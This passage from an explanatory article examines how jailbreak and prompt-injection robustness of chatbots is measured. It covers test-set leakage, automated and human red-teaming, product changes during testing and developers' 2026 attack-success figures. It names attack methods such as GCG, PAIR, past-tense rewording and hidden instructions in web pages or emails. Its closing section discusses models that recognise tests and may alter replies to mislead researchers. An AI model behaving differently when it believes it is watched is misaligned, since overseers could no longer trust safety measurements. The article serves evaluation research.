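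The requests are also very alike. Most are short, direct questions in English, with no earlier conversation. HarmfulQA, one of the larger collections, includes 20 requests asking how to use cultural studies for some harmful purpose. Beyer and colleagues think this narrowness helps explain why putting a request in the past tense or translating it has worked so well as an attack. A model that has learned to refuse requests written in one style will pass a test that uses only that style.

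They suggest picking out cases where users really sought harmful help from collections of real chats, such as WildChat, which contains conversations with ChatGPT. Other languages are harder to add. Safety training in one language doesn't reliably carry over to another, so English results may be a poor guide to how safe a chatbot is in Polish. But testing in Polish requires Polish speakers to write the requests and check the replies, and most judge models were trained mainly on English. Models also differ in the languages they can handle. Beyer and colleagues say they aren't sure how best to solve this.

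### When the test leaks into the training

Developers can train a model on a public list of test requests, deliberately or not. They might instead train on different requests from the same collection, which are worded similarly. The attack's target can also leak into training, if developers train the model to avoid openings such as "Sure, here is".

Beyer and colleagues ran a small experiment on this last kind of leakage. They took a harmless request for a blog post about a piece of software and measured how probable a reply beginning "Sure, here's a blog post" was under different models. The results differed widely. Several safety-trained models, including ones trained with CAT, gave this opening an extremely low probability even though there was nothing to refuse, most likely because their developers had trained them on data containing similar openings.

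The experiment measured only the probability of one harmless reply, so it doesn't show how much leakage inflates robustness scores. R2D2, which resisted GCG but not PAIR, is a more direct sign of the problem.

### Four ways to keep a test fresh

Researchers have proposed several remedies for stale tests. The ones that do most to keep a test fresh also tend to make its results harder to compare:

| Remedy | Freshness | Comparability |
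|---|---|---|
| Separate training and test lists | Low: the test requests stay the same | High, if everybody uses the same lists |
| New hidden requests every few months | Good, until each set becomes public | Lower: one set may be harder than the next |
| Machine-generated prompts | High: the search adjusts to the model | Low: each model faces different prompts |
| Human red teams | Highest for new kinds of attack | Lowest: results depend on who took part |

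Keeping separate lists for training and testing is the easiest measure to introduce. Beyer and colleagues want each new dataset to come with fixed, non-overlapping parts for robustness training and testing. They also propose a small development set for quick experiments, with the full set reserved for a paper's main claims, but they see a risk that researchers will use only the small set once reviewers accept it. The training and test parts also still share a style, so a model can learn that style from one and look robust on the other.

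New hidden sets deal with old requests more directly. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing one about every quarter, as some tests of general ability already do. Results from different quarters are hard to compare, however, because one set may be easier than another. Suppose chatbot A has an attack success rate of 20% on 300 requests released in spring, and chatbot B has 15% on 300 released in summer. If A is then run on the summer requests and scores 8%, those requests were easier and A is the safer of the two. This correction requires the spring version of A, which an outside tester may not have access to if A is a closed model.

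Larger datasets would also help, because a tester could use part of one and keep the rest hidden for later. Beyer and colleagues name AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, as a step towards larger safety datasets. They also cite a 2026 MLCommons paper on benchmarking jailbreaks as progress towards a shared way of judging them.

Machine generation replaces the list with a search. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, start with prompts in six categories of failure, including data leaks and misuse of tools. A language model writes variations, a detector scores the replies, and the search keeps prompts that either score higher or add something new. Left alone, such a search tends to find one weakness and produce endless versions of it, so Wei and colleagues also require a minimum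 level of coverage:

C(A) = (1/k) × the number of categories j in which max over p in A of V_j(p) > τ_j

A is the set of prompts, k is the number of categories, V_j(p) is the detector's score for category j on the reply to prompt p, and τ_j is the score at which the reply counts as a failure in that category. A set of prompts that exposes failures in four of the six categories has a coverage of 4/6, whether it exposes four failures or 400.

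On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the search found 47 confirmed weaknesses with the same number of queries that other methods used to find far fewer:

| Method | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 12 |
| Fixed templates | 18 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack | 23 |
| Wei and colleagues' search | 47 |

The difference from the experts is too large to be chance, but comparing them at equal numbers of queries may not be fair. A person probably gains more from an hour's thought than from another hundred queries, while a program can use the extra queries immediately. The totals also depend on how different two failures must be to count separately.

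A count of weaknesses also does not give a rate that testers can compare across models. If the same search finds 47 weaknesses in one model and 20 in another, the second may be more robust, or the search may be better at finding the first model's weaknesses. Testers could save the 47 prompts and try them on both models, but this would favour the second, because those prompts were found by searching for weaknesses in the first.

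Human red teams try to break a system before real attackers do. Rando and colleagues and Schwinn and colleagues both report that these teams still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. Many successful jailbreaks use long conversations, invented characters or ordinary persuasion, which are hard to turn into a number that an algorithm can maximise. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' result, because a program can find more weaknesses even if a person finds the worst one. But the evidence that the Rando and Schwinn papers cite dates from 2024, and automated attackers have improved since then.

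A red team's result is hard to repeat because the people differ in skill, learn as they go, and may already know tricks that worked on an earlier version. A report that forty experts found nothing serious is useful, but it doesn't give a success rate. A developer could make the result more informative by giving the same people the old and new models in random order, without saying which is which. The developer can then add the prompts that worked to the stored set for the next version. They are useful for checking that old faults haven't returned, but not for finding new ones.

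### Models that change during the test

A perfectly stable test can still give a new answer because the product has changed. Rando and colleagues complain that developers update closed models silently, and that testers face a whole system of filters and other processing, not a single model. Even open models show how much one stage of training can matter. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Tulu 3 8B after each of three successive stages:

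| Attack | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 31% | 52% | 54% |
| PAIR | 42% | 75% | 79% |
| JailBroken | 50% | 67% | 90% |

Every attack worked better on the model after further training. An outside tester who evaluated a closed chatbot after the first stage, without knowing that the developer had kept training it, would have badly overestimated the robustness of the product people were using.

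Smaller changes, such as edits to the system message, may matter as well. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared leaked copies of the system messages for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and found that the instructions on lists and bullet points had changed. The effect on jailbreaks is probably small, but a tester can't safely assume there is none. The style of a reply can sway some judges, and GCG's success rate fell by 30 points when Beyer and colleagues removed the system message from Llama 3.1 8B altogether.

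The launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a clearer example. The original system card described safeguards against using the model to help develop other leading models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that these safeguards could alter the user's prompt or the model's internal activity without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It dropped the secrecy within 48 hours. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated two days after launch, records that an earlier version of the card described the initial safeguards.

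Despite the 0.03% figure, somebody testing that subject might have triggered the safeguards constantly and mistaken a deliberately weakened reply for the model's full ability. Under the revised arrangement, a request that triggers the filters visibly goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. A tester who doesn't record the switch may still credit Fable 5 with replies that Opus 4.8 wrote.

The tester's behaviour can also change the product. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it treats accounts it considers higher-risk more conservatively when they use GPT-6 Astra. A researcher who sends hundreds of forbidden requests may well look like a high-risk user. The results would then mix early replies to a new user with later replies to a suspected attacker. If the provider suspends the account halfway through, counting the remaining attempts as failed attacks would lower the success rate even though the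 model never replied to them.

These defences are sensible, and a test of the whole product should include them. Studying the model itself requires either an open model or the provider's permission to test without the defences. In both cases, testers should record the date and version, and send the same few control prompts at the start and end to check for changes. They should also keep the replies, because a judge that runs on a closed model can change too, as Schwinn and colleagues warn. Rescoring the old replies with the current judge then shows whether the judge or the chatbot has changed.

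### What developers reported in 2026

Companies publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and in separate announcements. These figures from 2026 look more comparable than they are:

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompt injection while operating a computer | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
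| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection by an automated attacker | Average per attempt | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Injection through material the model reads | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks | Not comparable | 41% not refused |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | Not comparable | 8.5% not refused |

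The figures for Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in March, are for a version without extra safeguards. With them, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, so a single figure for "prompt injection" would hide these differences. The rise from 17.8% to 78.6% is also slower than it would be if every scenario were equally vulnerable, because at least one of 25 independent attempts would then succeed more than 99% of the time. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to break than others.

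Anthropic's injection tests use both kinds of attack discussed above. According to *Gray Swan*, a web summary of tests on Claude Mythos Preview, the security company Gray Swan helps maintain a benchmark called ART with the UK AI Security Institute. The company also makes Shade, an adaptive attacker that gets up to 200 attempts in coding environments. Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected grading mistakes in ART, and the published results use the corrected grades. Anyone comparing them with older ART scores needs to know which grading each used.

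The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws on Anthropic's July card, in which Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios. This is a very good result, but the headline goes too far. Even if the 129 were a random sample of all such scenarios, attacks of the same strength could succeed in up to about 2.3% of them. The result also puts no upper limit on how often a better attacker could succeed.

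OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, is a model trained by playing against other models, with rewards for successful attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions in emails, web pages and other material worked about 75 times as often on Sol as direct attacks. The article adds that the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach. Sol's 3.77% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not comparable, because one is an average over single attempts, the other allows 15 attempts, and the attackers and environments also differ.

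OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its jailbreak set and Sol refused 59%. A model that doesn't refuse may still not give usable help, so the remaining 8.5% and 41% may overstate the rate of successful attacks. The comparison can also make a newer model look better than it is if the set contains prompts that succeeded against its predecessors. OpenAI also uses tests beyond the stored set. Its safety overview for Astra says internal and external jailbreak testing showed that the model is more robust, including in longer sessions.

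Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports mixed results on single-turn tests and no jailbreak of critical severity. The lack of critical jailbreaks depends on how hard people looked for them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are also the same model with different safeguards, so a result for Fable may not hold for Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors ten weeks later, sooner than most outside researchers could publish a study.

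Google disclosed less. A VentureBeat comparison from June found no published injection figures for Gemini 3 models, and the earlier article said the Gemini 3 card gave only relative improvements. A halving of successful attacks, for example, could mean a fall from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%. Both articles came out before Gemini 4. Of the four companies in the June comparison, only Meta used AgentDojo, a public test, as its injection benchmark, so outsiders can check its results more easily.

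### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews a system card with a section on "verbalized grader awareness", meaning model output that mentions being graded. Beyer and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models will adjust their replies to mislead researchers. They cite an experiment in which a model changed its behaviour after it was given a fictional account of its situation that included a reason to do so.

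Suppose the tenant's chatbot classifies 60% of test prompts as tests. It gives forbidden help on 1% of those prompts and on 5% of the ones it treats as real. The measured rate will be 2.6%, about half the rate that real attackers would see. The error could also go the other way, if a model helps more readily because it classifies the scenario as fictional and harmless. The measured success rate would then no longer be a safe lower bound for real use.

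Old public prompts and obviously artificial scenarios are probably the easiest for a model to recognise as tests. Testers can take requests from real conversations and compare the failure rate on these with the rate on standard test prompts for the same tasks. A gap doesn't prove that the model recognised the test, since wording alone can change its answers. Beyer and colleagues mention studying a model's internal activity as an alternative to judging its replies, which might eventually help testers tell whether recognition or wording caused the gap.
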